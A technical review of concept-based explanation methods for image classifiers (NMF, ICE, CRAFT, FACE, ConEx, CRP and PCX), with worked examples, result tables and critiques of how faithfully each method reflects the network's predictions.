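A standard procedure starts from a guess, then alternates between solving for the amounts with the directions fixed and solving for the directions with the amounts fixed. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers. The residual, $U=V-SP$, is what the directions fail to capture.

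Because the amounts can't be negative, the directions can only add to one another and never cancel. In practice this tends to produce recognisable parts. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older factorisation, allows negative amounts and fits the activations more closely. Clustering with k-means puts each place in exactly one cluster, so it can't describe a place with both ear and grass. (Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, are a fourth option.)

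Fel and his co-authors compared PCA, NMF and k-means on the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, using ten ImageNet classes. The relative errors were 0.54, 0.57 and 0.66, respectively. They also extracted the directions again from different subsets of the pictures and measured how much they changed. The directions changed much more with PCA (0.38) than with NMF (0.14) or k-means (0.08). NMF is a reasonable compromise, but judging by its relative error, it still misses a large part of the activations.

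### ICE: dividing one class score among concepts

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies NMF to the last convolutional layer. The method, ICE, does most of its computation once per class. It runs training pictures of the class through the network and stacks the activations from every position of every picture into one matrix. ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions, so 100 pictures give 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns. The factorisation reduces the 2,048 filters to a few dozen directions at most.

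ICE shows what a direction responds to by picking the pictures with the highest average amount of that direction and highlighting the places where the amount is in the upper half of its range. This interpretation feedback is the same for every new photograph.

ICE also computes how much each direction counts towards the class. In a network of the simple design, a direction's weight is the sum of the filters' output weights, each multiplied by the filter's share in the direction. If the three filters above have weights 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 for "cat", the ear direction has weight $2\times0.4+1\times0.2=1.0$ and the grass direction has weight $1\times0.2-3\times0.1=-0.1$.

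For a new photograph, ICE keeps the directions fixed and solves only for the amounts. It averages them over all positions and splits the class score $y_c$ into contributions:

$$y_c=\sum_i \bar{s}_i\,(p_i\cdot w^c)+\bar{u}\cdot w^c+b$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the average amount of direction $p_i$, $w^c$ holds the filters' weights for the class, $\bar{u}$ is the average residual and $b$ is a constant. In the example the averages are 1.25 for ear and 0.75 for grass, so ear contributes 1.25 to "cat" and grass contributes −0.075. The total, 1.175, matches the score computed directly from the three filters because the residual is zero. The amounts of one direction across the 7 by 7 grid form a map of where that concept appears. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph makes it as imprecise as ProtoPNet's boxes.

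Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas mark ICE "No" in the column on explaining predictions. Their description of ICE covers the directions and the highlighted pictures but omits the class weights. But Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that ICE provides "both local and global" explanations, and they split the scores for one photograph of a dog and a cat as an example. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) also credits ICE with both kinds.

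ICE's contributions use the network's own output weights, so they change if someone asks about another class or randomises the last layer. The "No" is therefore wrong for ICE, though it was defensible for Network Dissection.

ICE tested the approximation by passing the rebuilt activations $SP$ through the rest of the network. With 30 or more directions, this lowered classification accuracy by 2% to 5%. PCA kept the predictions closest to the original, NMF was nearly as close, and k-means did worst. The exact formula above applies only to networks of the simple design. For earlier layers, ICE has to estimate each direction's weight as an average slope over many pictures.

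Zhang and colleagues also ran a study with 157 people in nine groups, one for each combination of three networks and three factorisation methods. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates of the same class. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they chose correctly 74.4% of the time for NMF, 66.3% for k-means and 37.8% for PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. NMF clearly beat PCA with all three networks, but beat k-means by a statistically significant margin only with Inception-v3. The task measures whether people can recognise a concept, not whether the concept explains the label.

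### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and Sobol indices

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) starts from the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, so that the concepts also cover the network's mistakes. It cuts random crops from these pictures, enlarges each one, runs it through the network and averages each filter's map into one number. Each row of the matrix therefore describes a crop rather than a position. NMF then finds 25 directions for the class. For "chain saw", the most important ones seem to respond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

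ICE's factorisation pools the rows from all positions and fits one set of directions to them. The CRAFT paper says that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts, but that doesn't follow from this factorisation.

Some directions blend several patterns, because late layers group together everything that belongs to a class. CRAFT can split such a direction by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. In a test of the resulting sub-concepts, 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 others looked for the odd one out among five crops. Accuracy rose from 70.2% with concepts to 74.8% with sub-concepts among the machine learning group, which could be chance (p = 0.18), and from 61.1% to 67.0% among the others (p = 0.043). Given a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, both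 groups chose the sub-concept as the better fit about three times in four.

CRAFT measures importance by disturbing the amounts. It multiplies them by random numbers $M_1,\dots,M_r$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the class score $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the average variance that remains when every multiplier except $M_i$ is fixed, as a share of the total variance:

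$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The symbol $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. If a concept has no effect on the score, its index is zero.

In the earlier example of two units with a capped total, gradients and single ablations gave both units zero importance. The index gives each of them 0.6, because random multipliers often bring the total below the cap. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction. However, variance has no sign, so a concept that lowers the score gets the same index as one that raises it by the same amount.

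Fel and his co-authors tested the ranking on 100,000 ImageNet pictures and repeated the test with five random seeds. Removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores, which use the slope of the class score along each direction.

CRAFT computes the directions and indices once per class. For a new picture, it solves for the amounts and draws a map for each concept. Averaging the layer's activation maps discards positions, so CRAFT has to trace the amounts back to the pixels. An ordinary backward pass fails because the amounts come from solving an optimisation problem rather than from a formula. CRAFT instead uses implicit differentiation, which derives the gradients from the conditions that the best amounts must satisfy. Grad-CAM or another gradient method can then run with the amount of a concept in place of the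 class score.

In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT's two maps mark "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. This plausibly explains the mistake, but the maps show only where the concepts appear, and CRAFT ranks the concepts using "shovel" pictures in general. As published, CRAFT therefore doesn't measure how much the ski pants contributed to this particular label, whereas ICE's formula would.

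### Can people predict the classifier after seeing CRAFT?

CRAFT used an existing benchmark to test whether explanations help people predict a classifier's labels. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's labels and an explanation. They then predicted the labels for seven new pictures without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. Each concept condition had 22 to 32 participants, and each person saw only one kind of explanation.

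| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The benefit was large for huskies and wolves, where the task was to discover a bias in the classifier. In the last round, people who had seen CRAFT's full explanations predicted 95.5% of the labels correctly, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. CRAFT barely beat a plain gradient heatmap on the leaves. On the foxes, no method improved on the baseline of no explanations, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse.

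The small differences deserve little weight because Fel and colleagues seem to have recruited people only for ACE and the two versions of CRAFT, and to have taken the heatmap scores from the earlier study. The benchmark also tests whether people learn a general rule about the classifier, so even the husky result is weak evidence that the explanation of any one picture was correct.

### When measures of importance agree

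Fel and colleagues (2023) point out that any method for scoring pixels can score concepts instead. The concept amounts replace the pixels as input, and the function being explained rebuilds the activations from them and runs the remaining layers. They derive seven new measures this way. For the penultimate layer, they prove that four are optimal on standard tests of faithfulness: gradient times amount, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the score over random masks.

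The four agree because everything after the penultimate layer is linear. If $u_i$ is the amount of a concept, $v_i$ its direction and $w$ the class weights, the rebuilt score is

$$y=\sum_i u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)+b$$

Occlusion sets $u_i$ to zero, which lowers the score by $u_i(v_i\cdot w)$. The gradient is $v_i\cdot w$, and multiplying it by $u_i$ gives the same number. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from zero, but the gradient is constant along that path, so the result is again $u_i(v_i\cdot w)$. RISE's averages contain other terms, but those don't affect the ranking. In the example with ears and grass, all four methods rank the concepts by the contributions 1.25 and −0.075.

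One test removes concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly the score falls. Another adds them to an empty representation, and a third correlates importance with the effect of random removals. When the score is a sum of the concepts' contributions, removing the largest first always lowers it fastest, so any measure that ranks concepts by contribution does as well as possible.

The theorem does not cover TCAV or the Sobol index. TCAV uses only the slope, so it ranks a concept with slope 2 and amount 0.1 above one with slope 1 and amount 3, although their contributions are 0.2 and 3. In a linear layer, the Sobol index is proportional to the square of the contribution, so it ranks a concept that contributes −2 above one that contributes +1, even though removing the first would raise the score. For a single picture, ICE calculates each concept's contribution as its amount times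 its slope, so it ranks concepts optimally.

In earlier layers, the scores are no longer linear and the measures can disagree. All three tests also gave worse results for ResNet-50's earlier blocks than for its last block.

The four measures agree on how to divide the rebuilt score among the directions, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The proof uses only linearity, so the result would also hold for 25 random directions. The theorem does not show whether the rebuilt score means much.

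Scoring concepts picture by picture is still a clear improvement on CRAFT's class-wide indices, particularly for explaining mistakes. Fel and colleagues found that peel texture was the leading concept in 90% of ResNet-50's "lemon" pictures. The network also labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel and a cathedral roof "lemon" because of its wedge shape. When the leading concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the label was correct only 40% of the time.

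### The network doesn't compute with the concepts

All these scores describe the rebuilt activations, but the network computes its prediction from the original ones. The difference is the residual. ICE's formula has a term for it, but no picture shows what it contains. The residual's size doesn't reliably indicate its effect on the prediction. For example, an error of 0.1 in a filter whose class weight is 10 changes the class score by 1.

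Ordinary NMF does not use these weights. It favours patterns that make up a large share of the activations, such as the grass in photographs of St Bernards, whether or not they affect the label. It may not find a separate direction for a weak pattern, even one that determines the label.

Some tests of faithfulness can't detect this problem. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) describes a measure of faithfulness as a surrogate, which computes an output from the concepts, and a metric, which compares that output with the network's. ICE's fidelity test makes this comparison, but tests that delete concepts from rebuilt activations only measure how the surrogate's output changes.

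*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison for ICE and CRAFT, using pictures that ResNet-34 had labelled correctly. In an extreme case, the network kept the correct label for only 40% of the "train" pictures when it used CRAFT's rebuilt activations. For "English springer", the labels stayed correct, but the probabilities still shifted considerably.

Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty to the factorisation. If $h$ stands for the layers that turn activations into class probabilities, FACE solves

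$$\min_{S\ge 0,\;P\ge 0}\tfrac12\|V-SP\|_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(V)\,\|\,h(SP)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The factor $\lambda$ weights the match in probabilities relative to the match in activations. With this penalty, every class in the test kept 100% of its labels.

The next table compares the three methods with 25 concepts each. The deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve as the most important concepts are removed, so higher is better. COCO contains images of everyday scenes, and the CelebA task classifies faces as having one of three hair colours or wearing a hat.

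| Data set and network | KL: ICE | KL: CRAFT | KL: FACE | Deletion: ICE | Deletion: CRAFT | Deletion: FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.346 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
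| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.649 |

FACE scores best in every comparison. Its lower KL divergence is expected, since FACE minimises it, and the gain over CRAFT is small on ImageNet with ResNet-34. The better deletion scores are more informative, although they are also computed from rebuilt activations.

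Bhusal and colleagues also guarantee that the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This limit is quite loose on ImageNet, where a divergence of 0.220 gives 0.66 and would allow a third of the probability to move from some classes to others. It is tighter on CelebA, the easy task, where a divergence of 0.021 would allow about a tenth to move.

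Matching the output also does not prove that the concepts divide the score as the network does, a weakness the learned gates shared. When the network is almost certain of a label, a single direction that raises that class could reproduce the probabilities fairly well, but the explanation would only restate the label. FACE limits this risk by still requiring the directions to fit the activations. On ImageNet and COCO, very large values of $\lambda$ did make the deletion and insertion scores worse.

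The choice of factorisation can change the reason a user sees. For the CelebA class "gray hair", CRAFT's leading concept shows hair, ICE's the forehead and FACE's facial features. FACE concludes that ResNet-34 relies on the face. But its deletion score on CelebA is only 0.031 above CRAFT's, about the size of the variation between runs, so there is little evidence for preferring its answer.

FACE extracts concepts for a whole class, and the paper lists the lack of explanations for single pictures as a limitation. It also includes no study with people. The residual can disappear completely only if the network is designed to compute its class scores from the concepts, as ProtoPNet does with its prototypes.

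### ConEx: named concepts, scored on the original network

*ConEx* finds concept directions without using rebuilt activations. Once per class, a language model lists visual attributes, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation program looks for each attribute in the training pictures. ConEx keeps the attributes that appear in at least 15% of the pictures and pass a test of how well they cover the object, which leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. To get a concept's direction, ConEx averages the activations of 100 segments that show the concept and subtracts the average for 100 segments that show other concepts.

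For a new image, ConEx first finds where each concept appears. It multiplies each filter's activation map by the concept's value for that filter, adds the maps and sets negative totals to zero, much as Grad-CAM does for a class. It then multiplies the result at each location by that location's relevance to the class score, which it gets by passing the score back through the layers.

Finally, it blanks out the concept's region $k$ and measures the relative fall in the probability $p_c$ of the class:

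$$w_k^c=\frac{p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus k)}{p_c(x)}$$

If blanking the beak lowers the "hornbill" score from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight of "yellow beak" is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The final heatmap is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by its weight.

This is explanation feedback by any definition, and there is no residual because the last step runs the complete network. But the weight measures the effect of the region rather than the concept. Blanking a yellow beak removes its shape and edges along with its colour, so "curved beak" would get nearly the same weight. A blank patch also looks unlike anything in the training pictures, so some of the fall in probability may come from the patch itself, not from the loss of what it covers.

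On ImageNet with ResNet-50, revealing ConEx's concepts one by one gave a score of 51.2, compared with 43.7 for ICE and 44.9 for ACE (higher is better). Masking them gave 8.7, compared with 11.3 for ICE and 10.8 for ACE (lower is better). These tests suit ConEx because it also computes its weights by hiding and revealing regions of the image.

A more independent test used FunnyBirds, a benchmark that measures the importance of a bird's parts by intervening on them. ConEx scored 0.64 for marking only the important parts and 0.92 for distinguishing between classes. The best scores among five heatmap methods were 0.61 and 0.88. The researchers supplied the parts as concepts, so the result supports ConEx's maps and weights but doesn't test how it discovers concepts.

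In a study, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx and 58.5% with ACE. The study didn't include ICE. The maps for single pictures work only for convolutional networks so far, although ConEx can rank concepts for whole classes in vision transformers.

The larger weakness of ConEx is that it can only report attributes that a language model associates with the class and that a segmentation program finds on the object. The ConEx paper suggests that such concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. This is a drawback in an explanation, because if a network recognised terns by the sky behind them, ConEx would still explain its prediction by beaks and wings. CRAFT starts from the activations, without a list of names, and it found jeans and a tree trunk among the reasons for "chain saw".

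## Concept Relevance Propagation: tracing a class score through chosen units

ConEx weights its concept maps with a backward pass from the class score. Bach and colleagues introduced this kind of pass in 2015 as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP usually produces a single heatmap, but it also gives every unit in every layer a share of the score. Most researchers treated those shares as a by-product, but Achtibat and colleagues used them to build the explanations in Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). CRP uses the existing filters of a trained network and needs no concept labels, retraining or factorisation.

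### Sharing out a class score

LRP hands the class score down one layer at a time. Suppose unit $j$ has received relevance $R_j$ from above. In the forward pass, the unit added up one term $z_{ij}=a_i w_{ij}$ for each input $i$, where $a_i$ is the input's activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them. The basic rule gives each input the fraction of the relevance that it supplied of the sum:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}$$

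When an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what those units pass back to it. The fractions for each unit sum to 1, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. If a unit also adds a constant, the constant takes a share and less relevance goes to the inputs. Units that ReLU set to zero receive no relevance.

In an invented network with two layers of weights, one low-level unit responds to brown texture and has activation 2, and another responds to dark spots and has activation 1. A fur unit adds these activations with weights 1 and 1, which gives 3. An eye unit adds them with weights −0.5 and 3, which gives 2. The "dog" score is the fur activation plus half the eye activation, or 4.

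On the backward pass, the fur unit receives a relevance of 3 and the eye unit receives 1. The fur unit's relevance is split two to one, into 2 and 1. The eye unit's terms were −1 and 3, which sum to 2, so brown texture gets −1/2 of its relevance, or −0.5, and dark spot gets 3/2, or 1.5.

| Input | Through fur | Through eye | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown texture | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dark spot | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
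| **Total** | **3.0** | **1.0** | **4.0** |

The last column is the ordinary LRP heatmap. The dark spot has the highest relevance of any input, although fur contributes three times as much as eye. Achtibat and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of a dog. The heatmap is most intense around the eye, but fur contributes more to "dog" in total because its relevance is spread over many more pixels.

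In a network made only of sums and ReLUs, the basic rule gives the same numbers as activation times gradient. For example, the "dog" score rises by 0.75 when the brown-texture activation rises by 1, so an activation of 2 gets a relevance of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

### Letting only one unit's relevance through

CRP blocks all the relevance in a layer except what reaches the chosen units. If $\theta$ is the set of chosen units, the rule becomes

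$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\;\mathbb{1}[j\in\theta]\;R_j(x\mid\theta)$$

where the indicator is 1 for chosen units and 0 for the rest. Choosing a convolutional filter lets through the relevance from its whole activation map. The two middle columns of the table are the CRP heatmaps for fur and eye, and their totals are the units' contributions. Each heatmap costs about one backward pass.

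If the user chooses two filters in the same layer, the method adds their heatmaps together. For filters in different layers, it keeps only the relevance that passed through both, which shows how the network builds one concept from others. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a filter for animals on branches drew on lower-level filters for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap marks several body parts, most strongly the head. CRP separates the prediction into contributions from filters for dots on the torso, stripes on the wings, and a red spot and a black eye on the head. The dotted texture contributes most. The red-spot filter also picks up a streak of red in the tail.

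Unlike activation overlays, CRP passes the class-swap check. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of VGG-16 filters that respond to buttons, including two for round buttons and one for keyboard layouts. The filters' activation maps look partly alike on photographs of laptops and remote controls. For the "remote control" score, the round-button filters receive positive relevance and the keyboard filter receives negative relevance. For the "laptop" score, the signs are nearly reversed.

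### Examples that activate a unit and examples that use it

A contribution means little to someone who doesn't know what the filter responds to. The usual remedy is to show the photographs with the highest activation, summed over all positions $p$ in the filter's map. Achtibat and colleagues add a second set, the photographs in which the filter has the highest relevance:

$$T_{\text{act}}(x)=\sum_p a_p(x) \qquad\qquad T_{\text{rel}}(x)=\sum_p R_p(x\mid\theta)$$

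The two sets can differ because a strong response may have no effect later in the network. If a filter feeds only units that ReLU sets to zero for a given photograph, its relevance for that photograph is zero, however active it is.

For example, the photographs that most activate filter 350 in the second-to-last convolutional layer of VGG-16 show brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse surface. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight are vehicles, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. Ranking by relevance instead puts alligator, limousine and crocodile at the top, and the highest-ranked photographs are mostly grey. The network seems to use the filter's response to coarse patterns mainly to recognise reptile scales.

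The difference also shows in individual predictions. In the alligator photograph where the filter is most relevant, it ranks second in its layer by relevance, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the ambulance photograph that activates it most, it ranks 27th, with 0.8%. Explaining "ambulance" by the filter's strong response would therefore credit a unit that contributed little to the prediction.

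The most-activating examples are interpretation feedback, since choosing them doesn't require a class score. The most-relevant examples depend on predictions for other photographs and show what the network uses the filter for. The contribution and heatmap for the new photograph explain its label.

Choosing examples by relevance also gives more stable results. Ranking photographs by the filter's highest activation instead of the sum often changes the most-activating set completely. For one filter, three of the four sets showed maritime scenes, while the set chosen by highest single activation mostly showed the legs of long-haired dogs. But relevance is proportional to the class score, so this method tends to select photographs that the network classifies confidently and may miss what the filter does in doubtful cases. Achtibat and colleagues sensibly suggest looking at both the most-activating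 and the most-relevant sets.

### Removing filters and asking people

To test the contributions, Achtibat and colleagues zeroed filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer in order of relevance. They used 250 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with more than 50% confidence. Removing the 14 most relevant of the 512 filters cut the network's output for the class by 85% on average, and removing 20 cut it by 95%. When they removed the least relevant filters first, the output didn't fall by 85% until only four filters were left.

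The ranking finds filters that matter, but their contributions don't predict how far the score falls when they are turned off. It takes 58 filters to account for 85% of the positive relevance, four times as many as it took to lower the score by 85%. Filters with negative relevance probably explain part of the gap, because they stay on and keep pulling the score down. Interactions between filters in the later layers may explain the rest.

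They also ran a study with 125 people recruited online, 25 for each of five explanation methods. They trained one VGG-16 to rely on a thick black border around the picture and another to ignore it. Removing the border lowered the class score by 31.2% on average in the first network and by 0.3% in the second. Each participant saw explanations for 14 pictures with borders and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. SHAP, in the table below, estimates the effect of image regions by hiding them in many combinations.

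| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with most-relevant examples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Participants who saw Integrated Gradients did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, yet they were the most confident. Participants did best with CRP, by a wide margin, but it got the lowest rating for clarity, perhaps because it showed four concepts, each with a heatmap and examples, instead of one picture.

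Comparing CRP with LRP is particularly useful because both use the same backward pass. Splitting the heatmap by filter and adding examples raised accuracy by 24 points, but some of that gain may come from the label suggested for each CRP concept. A captioning program wrote these labels, and the researchers refined them where they thought it necessary. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that people would discover an unknown one.

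### Watermarks, bare skin and plasters

Achtibat and colleagues found artefacts that nobody had planted. In one ImageNet photograph of a safe, the heatmap marked a horizontal band across the middle, where the image had a faint watermark. One of the filters involved was number 361, whose most-activating examples showed thin white lines such as spider webs and whiskers, while its most-relevant examples showed written characters.

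The researchers then looked for other classes in which filter 361 was highly relevant. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, and the filter contributed to those labels too. It also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers, so deleting it would have harmed predictions for other classes. The watermark helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't decisive, because the network still recognised it after the researchers zeroed the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark.

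The result was different for a photo of a man standing in the sea, which VGG-16 labelled "swimming trunks". The five most relevant filters responded to his upper body, skin and hair, and to the water. None focused on the trunks. Zeroing the filters that were most relevant on his skin quickly lowered the network's confidence.

The third case was a network that diagnoses skin lesions, trained on photographs that sometimes include colourful plasters. For one such photograph, CRP identified a filter that responds to plasters as the most relevant in its layer. To check this, the researchers copied the activations from the area of a plaster into the network as it processed 160 photographs without plasters. On average, this raised the score for a harmless mole more than that of any other class. In 25 other photographs, replacing the plaster's activations with those of plain skin lowered the harmless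 mole score.

This intervention is better evidence of a shortcut than a heatmap is, because it doesn't rely on LRP. It is weaker evidence about the plaster filter itself, because the researchers copied the activations of every filter in the area.

### Comparing a decision with what is typical of its class

If water contributes 20% to "flamingo", a user can't tell from a list of contributions alone whether that is normal for flamingos or a warning sign. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compare each decision with others of the same class. Their method, PCX, describes a decision by a vector $\nu$ that holds the relevance of every unit in a layer. It computes these vectors for all the training photographs of a class and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them. Each Gaussian represents one typical way of reaching the label, such as recognising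 flamingos that stand in water.

For a new photograph, PCX finds the nearest Gaussian and subtracts its mean $\mu$:

$$\Delta=\nu-\mu$$

Units with positive entries contribute more than usual, and those with negative entries contribute less. In one flamingo photograph, water contributed more than usual and the colour red less. The lower the probability of $\nu$ under the fitted mixture, the more unusual the whole decision is, so a program can flag low-probability cases for a person to check.

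A typical decision can still be wrong or rely on an irrelevant feature. For ImageNet's "carton" class, the most characteristic concept was a grey watermark in Chinese that covers the whole photograph. The outliers included a cluster of images of cats sitting in cartons, where the network used cat features as evidence of a carton. Many training photographs of ties are blurred, and a blurred picture of something else was judged a typical "Windsor tie". Someone therefore needs to inspect the typical patterns before PCX is used to validate new decisions.

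Dreyer and colleagues also compared several ways of scoring the units on 20 ImageNet classes. To measure faithfulness, they zeroed the units most relevant in the nearest typical pattern and recorded the fall in the class score. To measure coverage, they tried to match new decisions to the correct class among eight related animal classes. Higher is better for both, and each cell lists results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order. The $\varepsilon$ rule adds a small number to the basic rule's denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and the composite version uses different rules in different layers.

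| Score for each unit | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, $\varepsilon$ rule | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 |
| Activation times gradient | 12.2 / 14.2 / 6.7 | 56.2 / 66.3 / 50.8 |
| LRP, composite | 12.6 / 13.6 / 7.5 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 12.0 / 13.0 / 6.0 | 43.6 / 59.3 / 53.2 |
| Maximum activation | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 |
| Average activation | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |

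Both versions of LRP and activation times gradient are slightly more faithful than either activation score in all three networks. For VGG-16, the $\varepsilon$ rule scores 12.2 and the maximum activation 11.9. Guided backpropagation is slightly less faithful than the better activation score in the other two networks. All four methods lead the activation scores by much more in coverage, but part of that lead may arise because they start from the score of one class and so already have information about the label.

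PCX can also detect pictures that don't belong to any class. For networks trained on birds, it separated bird photographs from unrelated pictures with an average score of 98.0, where 100 is perfect. The best of three established methods, which uses only the highest class probability, scored 92.0. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, another of the three methods scored slightly higher than PCX.

Researchers have also applied CRP to models other than classifiers. In a network that outlines objects, an ordinary heatmap mostly repeats the predicted outline, so *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (2023) uses CRP to show which concepts contributed to that outline. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the same idea to disaster response.

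Other work is meant to make the examples easier to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), from the group behind CRP, uses a second model trained on several kinds of data to give each unit a vector that represents its meaning. People can then search a network's units and compare units across networks. *LLEXICORP* (2025) interprets the output of methods such as CRP for end users, which may help with the low clarity ratings.

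### The choice of propagation rule

The basic rule often gives noisy heatmaps in deep networks, so Achtibat and colleagues use a composite of three rules. They apply the $\varepsilon$ rule in fully connected layers, the $z^+$ rule in most convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first convolutional layer. The $z^+$ rule shares relevance only among inputs with positive contributions. The flat rule shares it equally among all inputs, whatever their weights.

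In the dog example, the $z^+$ rule gives all of the eye unit's relevance to the dark spot, because the brown texture's term was negative. The two inputs then get 2.0 each, instead of 1.5 and 2.5. Both rules keep the total at 4, so the total doesn't show which rule is right.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) shows how large the differences can be in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network without ReLU. The basic rule and gradient times input are no longer equivalent there. Their heatmaps had a rank correlation of only 0.12, and their faithfulness scores were 0.216 and 0.063. With another rule, the absolute relevances typically added up to 21 times the class score, because positive relevance of about 11 times the score was nearly cancelled by negative relevance of about 10 times the score.

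LRP can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Take the earlier example of two units whose total is capped at 1, and suppose both units are at 1. If the cap is a single step applied to the sum, LRP passes the score of 1 through that step and gives each unit 0.5. The same cap can be written as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u_1-u_2)$. In this version the ReLU outputs zero, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to the units. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and rewrite networks into a standard form before applying the rules.

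They also point out that CRP works with other backpropagation methods, though they admit that choosing a rule is a burden. In the PCX comparison, the $\varepsilon$ rule had much better coverage than the composite, but the composite gives cleaner heatmaps. The best rule for scoring units may therefore not be the best for drawing them.

The objection is weaker for contributions in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Only pooling and fully connected layers lie above it, and the composite uses the $\varepsilon$ rule in the fully connected layers, so these contributions closely match activation times gradient. The $z^+$ rule affects the heatmaps, which are computed from that layer down to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues found that backward passes using this rule are insensitive to later layers, so the contributions are more trustworthy than the fine detail of the heatmaps. For units in earlier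 layers, the contributions also depend on the $z^+$ rule. Networks built to give exact contributions, such as B-cos networks, avoid the problem.

### Filters that respond to several patterns

Filter 350 responds to cars as well as coarse patterns, so its contribution can mean more than one thing. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier findings that such filters are rare in ImageNet networks. They also argue that relevance reduces the ambiguity, because users can ask for the examples in which a filter matters most to one class. One filter's top examples looked varied until the researchers sorted them by class and found that the strawberries, ambulances and hens shared the colour red.

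When a filter responds to two patterns, the heatmap for a single photograph often shows which one it detected. A filter whose relevance falls on an alligator's scales, for example, probably isn't detecting a car. This doesn't work when both patterns occur in the same place, or when one class uses both.

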